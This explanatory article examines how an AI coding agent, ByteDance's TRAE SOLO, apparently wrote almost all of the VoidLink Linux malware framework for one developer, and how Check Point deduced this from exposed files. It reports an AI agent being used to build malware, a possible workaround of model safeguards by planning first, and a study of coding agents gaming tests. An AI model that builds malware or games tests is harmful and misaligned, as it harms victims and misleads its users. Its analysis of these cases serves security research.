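# How an AI coding agent was used to build the VoidLink malware

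## What is VoidLink, and what tools was it built with?

VoidLink is malware that gives an attacker lasting, hidden access to Linux servers in the cloud. The security company Check Point published the first description, Check Point Research's *Unveiling VoidLink* (2026), on 13 January 2026 and credited the malware to a group of highly skilled developers. Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026), published on 20 January, instead reported that an AI agent had written almost all of the code, probably under the direction of one person. The main evidence was a set of working files that the developer had left exposed on a server. According to those files, a first working version was ready about a week after the work began. The finding drew attention because the software was good, whereas earlier evidence of AI-written malware had come mostly from inexperienced criminals or from programs that largely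 repeated what open-source malware already did. Security Boulevard's *VoidLink Represents the Future of AI-Developed Malware* (2026) discussed the case alongside a report by the AI company Anthropic on a Chinese state group that had used Anthropic's coding agent to automate 80 to 90 percent of the work in an espionage campaign.

### What VoidLink does

VoidLink is a malware framework, a set of programs for controlling compromised computers, with parts that an operator can add or swap. The implant, the part that runs on the victim's computer, receives the operator's commands from a control server (also called command and control, or C2). VoidLink also includes rootkits, programs that hide other software from the computer's owner. Frameworks of this kind are common. Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the network company Cisco, compares VoidLink with several, including Cobalt Strike,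 a commercial security testing product that criminals also use.

The operator controls VoidLink through a Chinese-language web dashboard. One page lists the compromised machines, another generates new implants with a chosen set of functions, and a third sends add-on modules to machines already under control. Check Point Research counted 37 modules, most of which gather information or passwords, manage files, reach other machines or remove traces of the intrusion. One of the 37 was a test file that did nothing, and the researchers judged that another would not work as built.

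Companies that use the cloud rent servers from a provider, and those servers very often run Linux. VoidLink can tell which of five providers a machine belongs to (Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Alibaba or Tencent), and its developer planned to add three more. It also collects the credentials that programmers use to access source code repositories, so Check Point thought software engineers might be a target, either for spying or as a way into the products they ship. CTech quoted Eli Smadja of Check Point as saying that an intruder could take over a company's whole infrastructure, including the processes by which it develops and distributes software.

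It is less clear who was meant to use VoidLink. In January, Check Point guessed that it was built for commercial use, but could not tell whether it was intended for a criminal market, a single customer or even a legitimate security-testing firm. Cisco Talos pointed out that VoidLink records every action and has three levels of user, the lowest of which can only watch. Criminals seldom bother with these features, but an organisation needs them when lawyers or managers have to oversee an operation. Talos called the design "defense contractor grade."

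Check Point had seen no real infections by 13 January. A month later, Talos reported victims from September 2025 to January 2026, mainly technology companies and some in financial services. Check Point dates the start of the AI-driven work to late November, after the first of these attacks. Talos explains that the first attacks used version 1.0 and that the exposed plans belong to version 2.0. Talos also could not rule out that some or all of this activity was red teaming, in which an organisation has its own defences attacked as an exercise.

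### TRAE and TRAE SOLO

Check Point identified the developer's main tool as TRAE, a product of ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. TRAE is an integrated development environment (IDE), a program that combines the tools a developer needs to write, run and correct code, such as a text editor, a window for typing commands and a display of errors. Most IDEs have added some AI features, but ByteDance built TRAE around them.

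ByteDance released Trae abroad first, before the Chinese New Year of 2025, according to The Standard's *ByteDance debuts AI software development tool in China*. That edition ran on two American models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Chinese edition followed on 3 March with ByteDance's own Doubao model and two from the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to TechNode's *ByteDance launches Trae AI IDE in China with Doubao-1.5-Pro and DeepSeek models* (2025). Trae already had a mode in which the user described an application in plain language and the software built it.

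TRAE SOLO is an AI coding agent, a language model that can write files, run programs and tests, and continue from the results with little step-by-step direction. An agent runs the code and reads any error messages itself, whereas someone using an ordinary chatbot has to copy the code over, run it, and paste the errors back into the chat. Shen's *SOLO is All You Need*, ByteDance's announcement of the product, gives the example of a programmer who wants the system to send an email whenever a user resets a password. The programmer describes the goal in three short sentences. SOLO then finds the right place in the code, reuses what is already there, writes the new part, adds tests, and hands over the change for review. For a larger request, such as a login page, it writes a product specification before it starts coding.

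Shen's post is advertising, and it gives no measurement to support its promise of a tenfold gain in productivity. TRAE's changelog is a plainer description of what the agent can do and how much a user can leave to it. Users can write rules for the AI to follow throughout a project, and they can turn on a plan mode so that the agent sets out its steps before taking them. They can have it ask before each command or run everything automatically, and they can review every code change or skip the review. A project built with TRAE SOLO may therefore have had close supervision or hardly any.

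SOLO was also new. Early users needed an activation code as well as a paid Pro plan. According to the launch notice on hunted.space's *TRAE SOLO*, ByteDance opened it to everyone on 12 November 2025, with three free days, and TRAE had a million monthly users. Check Point dates the start of work on VoidLink to late November, about two weeks after SOLO became available to everyone.

The tool's name does not show whose model wrote the code. When Shen announced SOLO, it ran on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. TRAE later added Google's Gemini 3 Pro and let users connect models of their choice. Check Point Research named the programming environment in its January report, but not the model.

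### Spec-driven development

The developer's method, spec-driven development, also came from ordinary software work. In this method, an AI agent writes code to match a specification and plan written beforehand. *Spec-driven development*, a post on the blog of the software consultancy Thoughtworks, counts it among the most important practices to emerge in 2025.

Suppose the owner of a small guesthouse wants a booking website. The owner could ask a chatbot for a calendar page, then a payment form, then a confirmation email. Each piece may work, but the owner never mentioned that two guests must not get the same room on the same night, so eventually two do. The owner asks for a repair, which breaks the calendar because the model was given only part of the earlier work. People often call the loosest form of this style vibe coding, where the user describes what they want, accepts the result and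 reads little of the code.

With a specification, the owner first writes down what the site has to do. It must show which rooms are free, take a deposit, refuse a second booking of the same room for the same night, and let guests cancel up to two days before they arrive. The agent turns this into a design, which the owner corrects while it is still easy to change. Next comes a plan that splits the work into small tasks, each with a test to check whether it is finished. For the rule about double bookings, the test might have two imaginary guests reserve the same room at the same moment and check that only one succeeds. The agent starts writing code after the plan is complete.

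Programmers often group such tasks into sprints, which are short, planned blocks of software work that each end with something that runs. The first sprint for the guesthouse might produce just the calendar, and the second might add payment. Sprints are much older than AI agents, but Check Point Research explains that they suit agents because the developer can save the working version at the end of each sprint and go back to it if the agent spoils something later. The pause also lets the developer try the program by hand and adjust the specification before the next sprint.

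There is no settled rule for how much must be written down before work counts as spec-driven. Böckeler (2025), in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, compared three tools labeled spec-driven and found the definition "still in flux." Amazon's Kiro leads the user from requirements to design to a list of tasks. GitHub's Spec Kit has similar steps and adds a "constitution," a file of principles that the agent must always follow. In the third tool, Tessl, programmers maintain the specification and treat the code as secondary.

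Not everyone thinks detailed specifications are worth the effort. In *Spec-driven development* (2025), an entry in its regular review of new techniques, Thoughtworks warned that some of these tools produce specifications so long that people struggle to review them, and that detailed, handmade rules for AI might not scale. By April 2026, in *GitHub Spec Kit* (2026), the company saw teams taking two approaches. Some gave their agents very little structure and relied on the models to keep improving, while others preferred set workflows and detailed specifications. VoidLink's developer took the second approach.

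Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) describes a shift in legitimate programming during 2025, from asking a model for pieces of code to giving an agent structured instructions in text files. Few criminals seem to have made the same shift at the time. On the criminal forums that Check Point watches, most users still asked for malware as if they were typing a query into a search engine. The digest acknowledges, however, that capable people who work in a disciplined way leave far fewer traces on forums, so the forums are a poor guide to how many of them there are.

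### The public reports

Most of the public evidence about VoidLink comes from seven publications by five security companies.

- 13 January 2026: Check Point Research describes VoidLink and its functions, and attributes it to a group of developers.
- 16 January: Sysdig's *VoidLink threat analysis* (2026) examines the programs themselves. Sysdig, a cloud security company, already suspects that a skilled developer had help from AI.
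- 20 January: Check Point Research reports on the exposed files and concludes that an AI agent wrote almost all of the code.
- 9 February: Rhys Downing, in *VoidLink*, analyses one implant for the security company Ontinue. The date comes from Infosecurity Magazine's *VoidLink Malware Exhibits Multi-Cloud Capabilities and AI Code*.
- 10 February: Cisco Talos reports victims and links them to a group that it calls UAT-9921.
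- 26 March: Elastic Security Labs' *Illuminating VoidLink* studies a separate collection of source code for the rootkits. The only source for the exact day is VPN Central's *VoidLink rootkit uses eBPF and kernel modules to hide deep inside Linux*.
- 29 March: Check Point Research returns to the case in its digest and compares it with other criminal uses of AI.

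## How did researchers get to see the developer's files?

The developer left the files on a server that anyone could open. Check Point was already watching that server, because one of its researchers had come across an unfinished copy of VoidLink in December 2025 and the program contained the server's address.

### The December samples

The researcher was Sven Rath, who works in Vienna and had joined Check Point a few months earlier. His previous job was to test companies' defences by attacking their systems, and he wrote malware to do it. He and Pedro Drimel Neto, who leads Check Point's cybercrime research team, told the story in an interview with the podcast Cybersecurity Today, published on 24 January 2026.

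Rath was searching VirusTotal, where anyone can upload a suspicious file and have dozens of antivirus programs check it. Researchers can also search other people's uploads. Most malware targets Windows, and Rath wanted to find something interesting for Linux, so he set up a rule that picked out files containing parts of a rootkit. A few arrived each day, mostly compiled copies of open-source malware. But one was written in Zig, a fairly new programming language that Rath did not expect to see in malware. The program had a system for add-on modules, several rootkits and functions for cloud servers. Rath saw no new technique in it, but he thought it was very well engineered and could do a great deal.

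Rath does not know who uploaded the file. Malware developers often upload their work to VirusTotal to see how many antivirus programs detect it, and VoidLink's developer may have done the same. A victim or someone who found the file online could also have uploaded it, so its presence on VirusTotal did not prove that anyone had been attacked.

Check Point Research described the December find as a small cluster of samples, many of which still contained debug symbols, labels such as function names that help a programmer trace faults. Malware authors normally remove these labels because they also help anyone who takes the program apart, so their presence suggested that the samples were work in progress. But a line of text inside the program gave the version as 3.0, and Rath concluded that he had found a large framework, already in its third generation, that he had never heard of. Cisco Talos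 later described the exposed plans as belonging to version 2.0, which is hard to reconcile with the 3.0 label, though that label may have applied to only one component.

The implant had to contact its control server, so the program also contained that server's address. Rath found that he could download newer versions from the server. Each day's copy had new functions, and he could "barely keep up" with his analysis. Before leaving for a two-week Christmas holiday, he asked Check Point's threat intelligence team to monitor the address. He spent the holiday hoping that nobody else would publish first.

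### The open directory

When Rath came back, his colleagues had VoidLink's source code, its documentation and 37 add-on modules. They could also open the operator's dashboard, because the developer had mistakenly left it accessible without a login. The developer's other mistake was leaving an open directory on the server, a setting that lets visitors see a list of files and download any of them. Rath said the server was open for only a short time. Check Point's reports do not give the dates.

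Some of the most revealing files were helper files that TRAE had created automatically. These files preserve parts of what the user has told the agent. Check Point Research thinks they reached the server when the developer copied the source code there. If so, the developer may have copied a whole project folder without checking what else was in it.

Rath told the podcast that AI is bad at keeping an operation secret. He blamed the agent for leaving debug symbols in every build and for a control server that identified itself to visitors as VoidLink's. He attributed the open directory to the human developer. The interview also raised the possibility that the developer had noticed some of these problems but had not bothered to fix them by hand.

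### What Check Point recovered

Most of the documents were Markdown files written in Chinese. Markdown is a plain-text format with simple marks for headings and lists, and programmers commonly use it to write instructions for AI agents. Check Point Research lists eleven folders of these documents, which the table below groups into broader types.

| Material | What it included |
|---|---|
| Source code | The code of VoidLink itself |
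| Add-on modules | 37 compiled modules |
| TRAE helper files | An instruction document with key parts of the developer's early directions to the agent |
| Plans and designs | Schedules, task lists, descriptions of the architecture |
| Rules | Coding standards and specifications for how parts connect |
| Research and analysis | Technical studies, proposed solutions, comparisons of functions |
| Records of the work | Progress reports, bug reports, test results |
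| Operating documents | Deployment guides and descriptions of message formats |

Check Point did not have the full conversation between the developer and the agent, which is the largest gap in its evidence. The helper files preserve some of the opening instructions, but not a full record of what the developer typed afterwards. Such a record could show how often the agent failed, how many of its mistakes the developer caught, and whether the developer ever gave up on it and wrote code by hand. Without it, Check Point had to infer much of how the two worked together from the plans and the finished code.

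Other leaks have included some of this material. The security company CloudSEK found another Chinese-speaking operator's home folder open to the internet and mentions prompts typed by a human. Elastic Security Labs later obtained a separate collection of VoidLink files with numbered versions of the rootkit code, which show how a single component changed from one attempt to the next.

Rath said Check Point still did not know which model the developer had used. The developer had given the agent a text file about the design of the control system and some existing code to start from. Check Point learned of both from the instruction document, and its report describes only what the text file likely contained. It believes the existing code was minimal and that the agent's version replaced all of it.

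### Why Check Point changed its mind

Check Point's first report did not mention AI. It credited the developers with a strong command of Go, Zig, C and React (a toolkit for building web pages) and a deep knowledge of operating systems. It took the design and the "thorough documentation" as signs of a commercial product. According to Drimel Neto, the team had wondered whether someone was building a rival to existing malware frameworks, or whether a state was involved. Calcalist's *The long-awaited era of sophisticated AI-generated malware has likely begun* quotes Check Point as having suspected a "well-resourced organization."

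The first report already showed the dashboard, listed the modules and referred to documentation, so Check Point must have had at least some of the exposed material when it wrote it. The company's accounts differ slightly on the timing. In its March digest, Check Point Research places the leak after the first assessment, and Drimel Neto said that AI had fooled the team before the team had the rest of the source code. Rath remembers reading in the documents that three teams were at work, and believing it. "We fell into the trap," he said. Perhaps the files arrived in stages, but new files alone do not explain the reversal, because the team had at first misread some that it already had.

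The mistake is understandable because the AI-written malware that Rath and Drimel Neto knew consisted mainly of short scripts and simple functions. Rath said he could recognise such scripts almost at once from their comments, some of which had emojis. Comments are notes for human readers, and they disappear when a programmer compiles source code into a finished program, as VoidLink's developer had done with the December samples. The rapid pace of the work also seemed at first to point to an experienced group with plenty of resources, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *VoidLink Linux Malware Was Built Using an AI Agent, Researchers Reveal*.

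The researchers could compare that pace with the schedule in the plans, which laid out months of work with particular features due in particular weeks. Rath had been downloading the results as they appeared, and the features were arriving far earlier than planned. A large team might explain the program's rapid growth, but not why the work was so far ahead of the supposed team's own schedule.

The documents also looked machine-written. Check Point Research points to their rigid structure, uniform formatting and extreme detail, and Rath noticed the kind of grandiose statements that language models often produce. TRAE's instruction document showed that the developer had begun by asking the agent for a plan, and some of the recovered documents seemed to be its response. The source code followed the written coding rules so closely that Check Point had little doubt the rules had come first. The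 researchers concluded that an AI model had written the plan and an agent had then carried it out. On this account, Calcalist reports, the timetable was wrong because the plan assumed a team of humans would do the work, but AI did it instead.

In its second report, Check Point thanks a researcher who goes by @huairenWRLD for collaborating, and says this person investigated VoidLink after reading the first report. The second report does not specify what @huairenWRLD contributed or whether they had seen the exposed files.

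Working only from the programs, Sysdig suspected AI assistance four days before Check Point published its second report. Check Point's digest therefore exaggerates when it describes the AI's part in VoidLink as invisible until the leak. The leak did turn that suspicion into a well-documented case.

### Would a team have left the same files?

The files are strong evidence that AI wrote the plan and most of the code, but weaker evidence of how many people were directing it. Much of this evidence would look the same if several people had built VoidLink with AI tools, since legitimate programmers had also begun to give agents written specifications. Three programmers with an agent each could have asked a model for a plan, received one with a team for each programming language, and finished months early for the reason Check Point gives. Their code would probably have matched the coding rules too,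 since such rules are usually meant to make different people's work look alike.

Other traces would better distinguish a single developer from a team. Programmers who share a project usually keep it in a version control system, which records who made each change. Their files may carry different user names, and their task lists and bug reports tend to mention who is responsible for what. TRAE's helper files would probably also come from more than one computer. Check Point reports no such signs of a team. That counts in favour of a single developer, because the recovered material included progress reports and bug reports, where a colleague might easily have been named. But Check Point does not say whether it searched for such traces, and colleagues who talked in a chat program might have left few of them in the project folder.

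Rath also said that the developer wrote VoidLink on a MacBook, though he did not explain how the team knew this. The first report is consistent with his claim, since the faulty module among the 37 had been built for a Mac. A single laptop would fit a single developer, and Rath told the podcast that the team was "pretty much sure" only one person was involved.

The argument from speed also has a weakness, because Rath could see when a feature appeared on the server but not when someone wrote it. A group with code already finished could have added a little every day and looked just as fast. The exposed files make this less likely, because they include a dated test report that supports the figure of about a week. Older code would also have needed a thorough rewrite to match the new coding rules so closely.

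Outsiders can check only part of this reasoning, because the second report presents the files through screenshots, translated excerpts and summaries. More may have become public since then. In the abstract for *Spec-driven malware*, a talk scheduled for 14 October at the Virus Bulletin security conference, Rath (2026) promised to show recovered files and what the specifications looked like. He also planned to present a previously undocumented successor to VoidLink, written in a different programming language, Rust.

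## What did the developer do, and what did the AI agent do?

According to Check Point, the developer chose what to build, gave the agent some notes and a little code to start from, and asked it for a plan. The agent wrote the plan and then almost all of the code. The developer probably also tested the results and corrected the plans, but the evidence for that is weaker because Check Point never had the full conversation between the developer and the agent.

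The table follows the stages Check Point Research described in January. Its last column separates what the researchers could read in a file from what they concluded. They hedged many of their conclusions with words such as "likely" and "appears," which some press accounts left out.

| Stage | Developer's part | Agent's part | Files | Observed or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting material | A text file about the control system, a small body of code, general guidelines | None | TRAE's instruction document | Observed references to the text file and the code; inferred what they contained |
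| Request for a design and plan | Asked for both before any code | Replied that it would begin once it had the text file | TRAE's instruction document | Observed, in TRAE's summary of the exchange |
| Plan for three teams | Not known | Wrote schedules, task lists and designs | Development plans, design documents | Observed the plan; inferred that AI wrote it |
| Coding standards | Not known | Probably wrote them with the plan | Standards and specifications | Observed that the code follows them; inferred that AI wrote them |
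| Sprints | Probably reviewed and redirected the work | Wrote almost all of the code | Source code, progress reports | Observed the code; inferred that the agent wrote it sprint by sprint |
| Testing | Probably tried the program by hand | Probably wrote and ran tests | Test reports, bug reports | Observed the reports; inferred who did the testing |
| Deployment | Probably copied the files to the server | Probably wrote the guides | Deployment guides | Observed the guides; reported no sign that the agent distributed anything |

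### What the developer supplied

TRAE's instruction document is the closest thing to a record of the developer's opening request, but it is a list of key points rather than a transcript. The last point is the agent's confirmation that it will start when it receives the text file. The developer's own words may have been much shorter than the list, or more detailed.

The text file matters most for deciding who designed VoidLink. Check Point thinks it held the first ideas for the control server and the parts around it. The agent did most of the design if the file was only half a page of wishes, but mostly filled in the developer's design if the file was long and precise. Check Point leans towards the first possibility, calling the starting point a "thin skeleton," but its report doesn't reproduce the file or give its length.

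Check Point does not say who wrote the existing code. It believes that the agent later rewrote all of it, so perhaps none of the original lines survived. The old code may still have shown the agent which functions the program needed and how they fit together. Cisco Talos reported that attackers had been using a version 1.0 since September. If the developer had that version, the agent may have had a working example to improve on. But Check Point describes the starting code as minimal, which makes this less likely.

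The developer asked for an architecture and a technical roadmap, and told the agent not to write any code yet. Check Point could not tell whether the developer did this for efficiency or to get around the model's safeguards. But planning first was a normal way to use SOLO, which ByteDance advertised as "plan-first" in its launch notice on Product Hunt, a website where companies announce new products.

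Ordinary programmers divide the work at this stage in much the same way. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, interviewed 21 people who use spec-driven development, eight of whom had built tools for it. Nearly all of them had an agent draft the specification while they explained what they wanted and corrected the draft. Some found that this clarified their intentions, because reading the draft helped them see what they had not yet decided. VoidLink's developer may have used the agent's plan in the same way, to settle questions the text file had left open.

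According to Check Point, VoidLink's developer also had the AI turn general guidelines into an architecture. Leaving the architecture to an agent was a bigger step in 2025. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) examines the writings of four well-known programmers who adopted coding agents early. All four let agents draft documents and suggest alternatives, but made the decisions about architecture and technology themselves.

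The difference may be smaller than it sounds, because someone who reads an agent's proposal and approves it has still made the decision. But Check Point does not report whether the developer changed anything in the proposal. It is also not known whether the developer or the model chose Zig, the unusual language that caught Rath's attention in December.

### The plan and its three teams

The earliest planning document is dated 27 November 2025. It sets out sprints for three teams and assigns each a programming language (Zig for Core, C for Arsenal and Go for Backend). Check Point Research's first report had described the supposed group of developers as highly proficient in the same three languages. The plan also refers to companion files that were to describe each sprint in detail. Other folders held designs for the architecture and its modules, technical studies and lists of features, with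 a team responsible for each piece of work.

VoidLink's documents covered more than the plans that programmers usually publish. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) examined plan files in open-source projects and found that they most often listed the steps to take, the files to change and the ways to test the result. It found none that clarified requirements or explored possible designs. VoidLink's documents included research and experimental designs, so its developer seems to have started using AI earlier in the work than those programmers did. The comparison is loose because the study could only examine plans that people chose to publish.

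Core, Arsenal and Backend were divisions in this plan, though press accounts have sometimes made them sound like separate AI workers. For example, TechRadar's *Hackers have finally made sophisticated AI generated malware* says the code's development was "split between three AI 'teams'." Security Affairs' *VoidLink shows how one developer used AI* is closer to the evidence in saying that the agent divided the work across three "virtual teams." Check Point Research also called the teams virtual in its March digest.

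Nothing published shows three agents running in parallel. It was technically possible, since ByteDance promised parallel work in its launch notice and listed "sub agents" for specialised parts of a task. But the plan would have looked the same if one agent had written the control server first and a rootkit afterwards. Records of several agents working at the same time would settle the question, but Check Point describes none.

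Check Point does not explain why a plan for one person included three teams. A likely reason is that language models learn from existing project documents, and companies usually divide a system of this size among teams. The division can be useful even when nobody belongs to the teams. It breaks a large program into parts, each with its own programming language and task list, and means the plan has to specify how the parts will exchange information. VoidLink's files included a folder describing the messages that its components send to one another.

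### The coding standards

The first roadmap came with a set of coding standards. These usually cover things such as how to name variables, what to write at the top of each file and how to handle errors. Companies use them so that programmers can easily read each other's work. They also leave an AI agent fewer choices that it might make differently from one day to the next.

Check Point published a side-by-side comparison of the file headers (the notes at the top of each source file) in VoidLink's code and those the standards prescribe. The headers match, and the researchers found that the code's structure and the way it implements its functions also match the standards.

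The match between the coding standards and the code is the strongest link between the documents and the finished program. The standards were part of the initial roadmap, which helps to rule out the possibility that an agent wrote them later to describe existing code. The match is weaker evidence of who wrote the standards. Check Point's digest treats them as part of the plan that the agent generated, but the developer could have added or changed rules before the coding began, and the published excerpts would not show this.

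Rules this detailed go against the advice of most of the spec-driven development toolmakers whom Agarwal and colleagues interviewed. They wanted a specification to describe what the software should do, with instructions for building it left out or put in a separate file. But after having a language model judge 1,000 documents from 266 active open-source projects, the researchers estimated that 77.6 percent of specifications included details of how to write the code. Users added more of this detail when a task was complex or when they doubted the agent could manage it alone.

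### The sprints

Check Point's two accounts differ most in how confidently they describe the coding. In January, the company wrote that the model had "likely" followed the plan to build and test VoidLink, and that the source was "apparently" developed according to the sprints. Its March digest stated without qualification that the agent implemented the framework sprint by sprint and that each sprint ended with working, testable code. The digest cites no new files that would explain the greater certainty.

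The January wording fits the evidence better. The researchers had schedules of what each sprint should produce, progress reports, and source code that contained the planned features. They had also watched new functions appear on the server. This evidence is consistent with an agent that worked through the sprints in order, but also with a developer who skipped some sprints, combined others or asked for a feature early. Code saved at the end of each sprint would show the actual order, but Check Point does not mention having any.

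According to the digest, the plan also contained acceptance criteria, which are conditions a feature must meet before it counts as finished. They matter a good deal when an agent does the coding, because the agent can check its work against them instead of judging for itself when to stop. For example, if the task is to add a search page, a criterion might be that a search for a customer's surname must return every booking under that name within a second.

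### How a plan and tests help on a large project

Suppose a bicycle rental shop wants an AI agent to write a program that lists its bicycles, records who has rented them, sends reminders and charges late fees. The language model behind the agent can take only a limited amount of text into account at once, called its context window. A small program fits inside it, but as this one grows, the agent will at some point write the late-fee code without the rental code in its context window.

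Suppose the rental code gives each customer 24 hours, but the agent writes the late-fee code as if bicycles were due back at closing time. A customer who rents one at noon on Monday would then be charged a late fee that evening. Each part works as intended, and the mistake appears only when the two run together. A written plan prevents this by stating the rental period in a file that the agent reads before every task. One toolmaker told Agarwal and colleagues that such files keep the agent from starting "from zero every time."

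The plan also puts the tasks in a workable order. The program needs a list of bicycles before it can record a rental, and it needs a recorded rental before it can calculate a late fee. An agent that starts with the fees has to write temporary code for everything they depend on, and may later fail to replace it.

Tests catch changes that break earlier work. In the first sprint, the agent might write a test to check that a bicycle rented at noon on Monday is due at noon on Tuesday. When the shop introduces weekend rentals weeks later, the agent might change the calculation and accidentally give every customer two days. The old test would then fail, and the agent could use the error message to fix the calculation before the mistake affects any customers.

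*LoopsBench* (2026), which evaluated coding agents on long projects, found that the agents' own plans missed many of the dependencies between tasks. The agents also wrote few tests as they worked, so their earlier code had little protection against later changes. The study linked their performance to how well they maintained their plans, code and tests. This suggests why a detailed initial plan could have helped with VoidLink, although the study did not test that directly.

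The evidence from working programmers is also mixed. Most of the people in Agarwal and colleagues' study thought that specifications made their agents more reliable, but they also spent more time planning and reviewing. They could not separate the benefit of the specifications from that of better models released over the same period. One team wrote on Reddit that after months of spec-driven development it "couldn't prove it improved the code."

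For VoidLink, too, it is hard to say how much of the result came from careful planning and how much from a model that could have worked from a rougher plan, because the model is unknown. Ververs and colleagues say coding agents became markedly more reliable in November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. VoidLink's developer began work at the end of that month.

### Test reports and bug reports

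The most informative test file, dated 4 December, shows that VoidLink already worked by then and had grown to more than 88,000 lines of code. Other folders held validation reports, bug reports, repair summaries, and weekly or milestone progress updates.

The agent could have produced most of these without much prompting. SOLO normally writes tests as it works and, according to Shen, finishes a task with a summary of what it has built. A folder full of progress reports may therefore just mean that SOLO was running with its usual settings, although in a human team it would be a sign of careful management.

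Check Point has given slightly different accounts of who did the testing. Its short article for a general audience, *VoidLink Signals the Start of a New Era in AI Generated Malware*, says the developer appears to have relied on AI to guide the tests, among other things. Its longer January report says this way of working leaves the developer to do the testing and integration (making the parts run together). Both may be right, because an agent can run hundreds of small automated checks while a person starts the whole program, clicks through the dashboard and notices when something is wrong.

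An agent's report that its tests passed is weak evidence that the software does what its developer asked for. *Building to the Test* (2026) describes an experiment in which coding agents had to build a library, which is reusable code for other programs. When the agents could check their work against the tests, they passed by putting the necessary behaviour into a throwaway demonstration program, while the library itself was missing or did nothing. When they had no access to the tests, they built too little of the library.

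Tests written by agents also have weaknesses. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) compared tests written by three agents with tests written by people. The agents' tests were more thorough overall, but their advantage was smaller on larger projects, and on large projects one agent did only about as well as the human programmers. Some tests still passed after the researchers removed the code inside the function they were meant to check. These empty tests were rarest in Python, which is very widely used, and most common in Rust. VoidLink was large, and much of it was written in Zig, which is less widely used than Rust.

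The main parts of VoidLink clearly worked, and in this case, at least, there is better evidence than the test reports. Check Point took apart copies of the program and tracked new functions as they appeared, and Talos later reported victims of an earlier version. The add-on modules varied more in quality, and the developer would probably have noticed the faulty one if they had tried each module before putting it on the server.

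### The deployment guides

The recovered files included a folder of deployment guides, with quick-start instructions and directions for production use. Deploying software means installing and starting it on the machine where it will run, and "production" means real use rather than testing. For the bicycle shop, a deployment guide would explain how to put the rental program on the shop's server and connect it to the customer list.

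This folder is the only basis for claiming that AI prepared VoidLink for distribution. The guides show that somebody, probably the agent, wrote instructions for installing some part of the system, perhaps only the control server and its dashboard, which an operator has to set up before using the framework. Check Point states the folder's purpose but does not describe what the guides contain. It also does not report that the agent sent VoidLink to a customer, placed it on a victim's computer or looked for anyone to attack. Talos found victims but did not trace those attacks to an AI agent.

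SOLO could have done some of the installation itself. ByteDance advertises that the agent can build a website from a description and put it online, and putting a control server online involves many of the same steps. But the only published evidence about installing VoidLink is the written guides, and coding agents often write such guides whether or not anybody intends to follow them.

### The developer as product owner

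Check Point compares the developer to a product owner, a role in Scrum, which is a common way of organising software teams around sprints. Ververs and colleagues explain that the product owner alone decides which requirements the software has to meet. The rest of the team builds the software, and for VoidLink the agent did that work.

Check Point's January report first compared a developer to a product owner when describing how Check Point repeated the work with the same tool. That passage is about what the pause between sprints allows any developer to do. The March digest applies the comparison to VoidLink's developer, saying they acted as product owner by "directing, reviewing, and refining." Infosecurity Magazine had already drawn a similar inference, reporting that the developer used regular checkpoints to make sure the code worked and followed instructions.

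The developer probably did some of this. Somebody had to start each stretch of work, and the project grew so quickly without failing that somebody probably also noticed when it went wrong. The bug reports are consistent with this, although an agent that runs its own tests can also find a fault, repair it and write the report. But the leftover debug symbols and exposed helper files suggest looser supervision.

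Legitimate programmers vary widely in how closely they supervise their agents. Most of the tool users whom Agarwal and colleagues interviewed read their specifications only in part or had another AI check them. Nearly all relied mainly on tests that an agent had written, and only some also read the code. One interviewee called the result "verification debt", meaning unchecked work that piles up and may have to be dealt with later. A product owner in this sense could study every change or accept whatever passes the tests, and the published files do not show which VoidLink's developer did.

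Comparing the developer to a Scrum product owner makes the developer's job sound easier than it was. A product owner does not have to know how to program, because others on the team can judge whether the code is sound. If Check Point is right that one person directed the work, VoidLink's developer had no such colleagues. The four programmers whom Ververs and colleagues studied had also handed much of their coding to an agent, but they still needed a deep understanding of software to design the system and recognise the agent's bad answers.

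## Did one person build it in a week?

A working version of VoidLink existed by 4 December 2025, a week after the date on the earliest plan that Check Point recovered. That version was less complete than the framework Check Point described in January. It may not have been the first, because Cisco Talos reports VoidLink victims from as early as September. One person probably directed the AI agent, but it is less clear whether that person worked alone.

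### From 27 November to 4 December

The earliest plan is dated 27 November, and the test report showing more than 88,000 lines of code is dated 4 December. Check Point Research calls the time between them a week in one place and less than a week in others, and Rath told Cybersecurity Today that the timestamps showed six days of work. They may have counted differently, or the implant may have started working a day before the test report.

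Evidence from outside the developer's files supports the end date. According to Check Point Research, someone had uploaded a compiled copy of VoidLink by then to VirusTotal, which keeps its own record of when it receives a file.

The start date is less certain because it depends on the developer's files alone. Check Point Research says only that the work "likely began" in late November. The developer already had some code and a text file about the control system, and Check Point doesn't date either. They could have taken an afternoon or several months to prepare.

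The agent may also have written some of the dates itself. Check Point Research attributes the many timestamps to the thoroughness of AI-written documents. A language model can get the date wrong if it does not check the computer's clock, but nothing published suggests that this happened. A start in late November also fits the release of TRAE SOLO to all users about two weeks earlier.

Check Point claims only that the developer had a "first functional implant" after the first week, by 4 December. Its researchers then watched the project grow from a working development build into a full framework as the developer added components and set up control servers. The dashboard and 37 modules described in the 13 January report could therefore have taken up to 47 days. Even then, Check Point Research noted, a feature that lets infected machines pass messages to one another was unfinished.

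Check Point wrote in its short article for a general audience that AI had let the developer plan, build and improve a complex framework "in days rather than months." That is fair for the first implant, but a month and a half is the safer figure for the whole framework.

### The 20-week and 30-week schedules

The earliest plan sets out 20 weeks of work for the three virtual teams. The exposed documents together cover more than 30 weeks, and Check Point Research does not explain the difference. Perhaps the agent extended the schedule when the developer asked for more features. Techzine gives the planned length as 16 to 30 weeks, but the 16-week figure does not appear in the text of Check Point's reports.

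Both schedules are estimates in documents that a language model probably wrote. Nobody tested them by giving the same work to a team of human programmers, which might have needed 10 weeks or 60.

Check Point's wording became less careful. In January, its researchers wrote that the source code "was presented as" a 30-week effort, which is accurate. In its March digest, Check Point Research described 30 weeks as the time that three teams would normally have needed. Its only evidence for this is the AI's own plan. A better comparison would be the time that human programmers spent on a similar framework, but Check Point does not give such a figure.

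The digest also describes the whole 30-week effort as finished in under a week. Rath saw features arrive well ahead of schedule, but Check Point has not shown that every planned feature worked by 4 December, and its account of the following weeks suggests that many did not.

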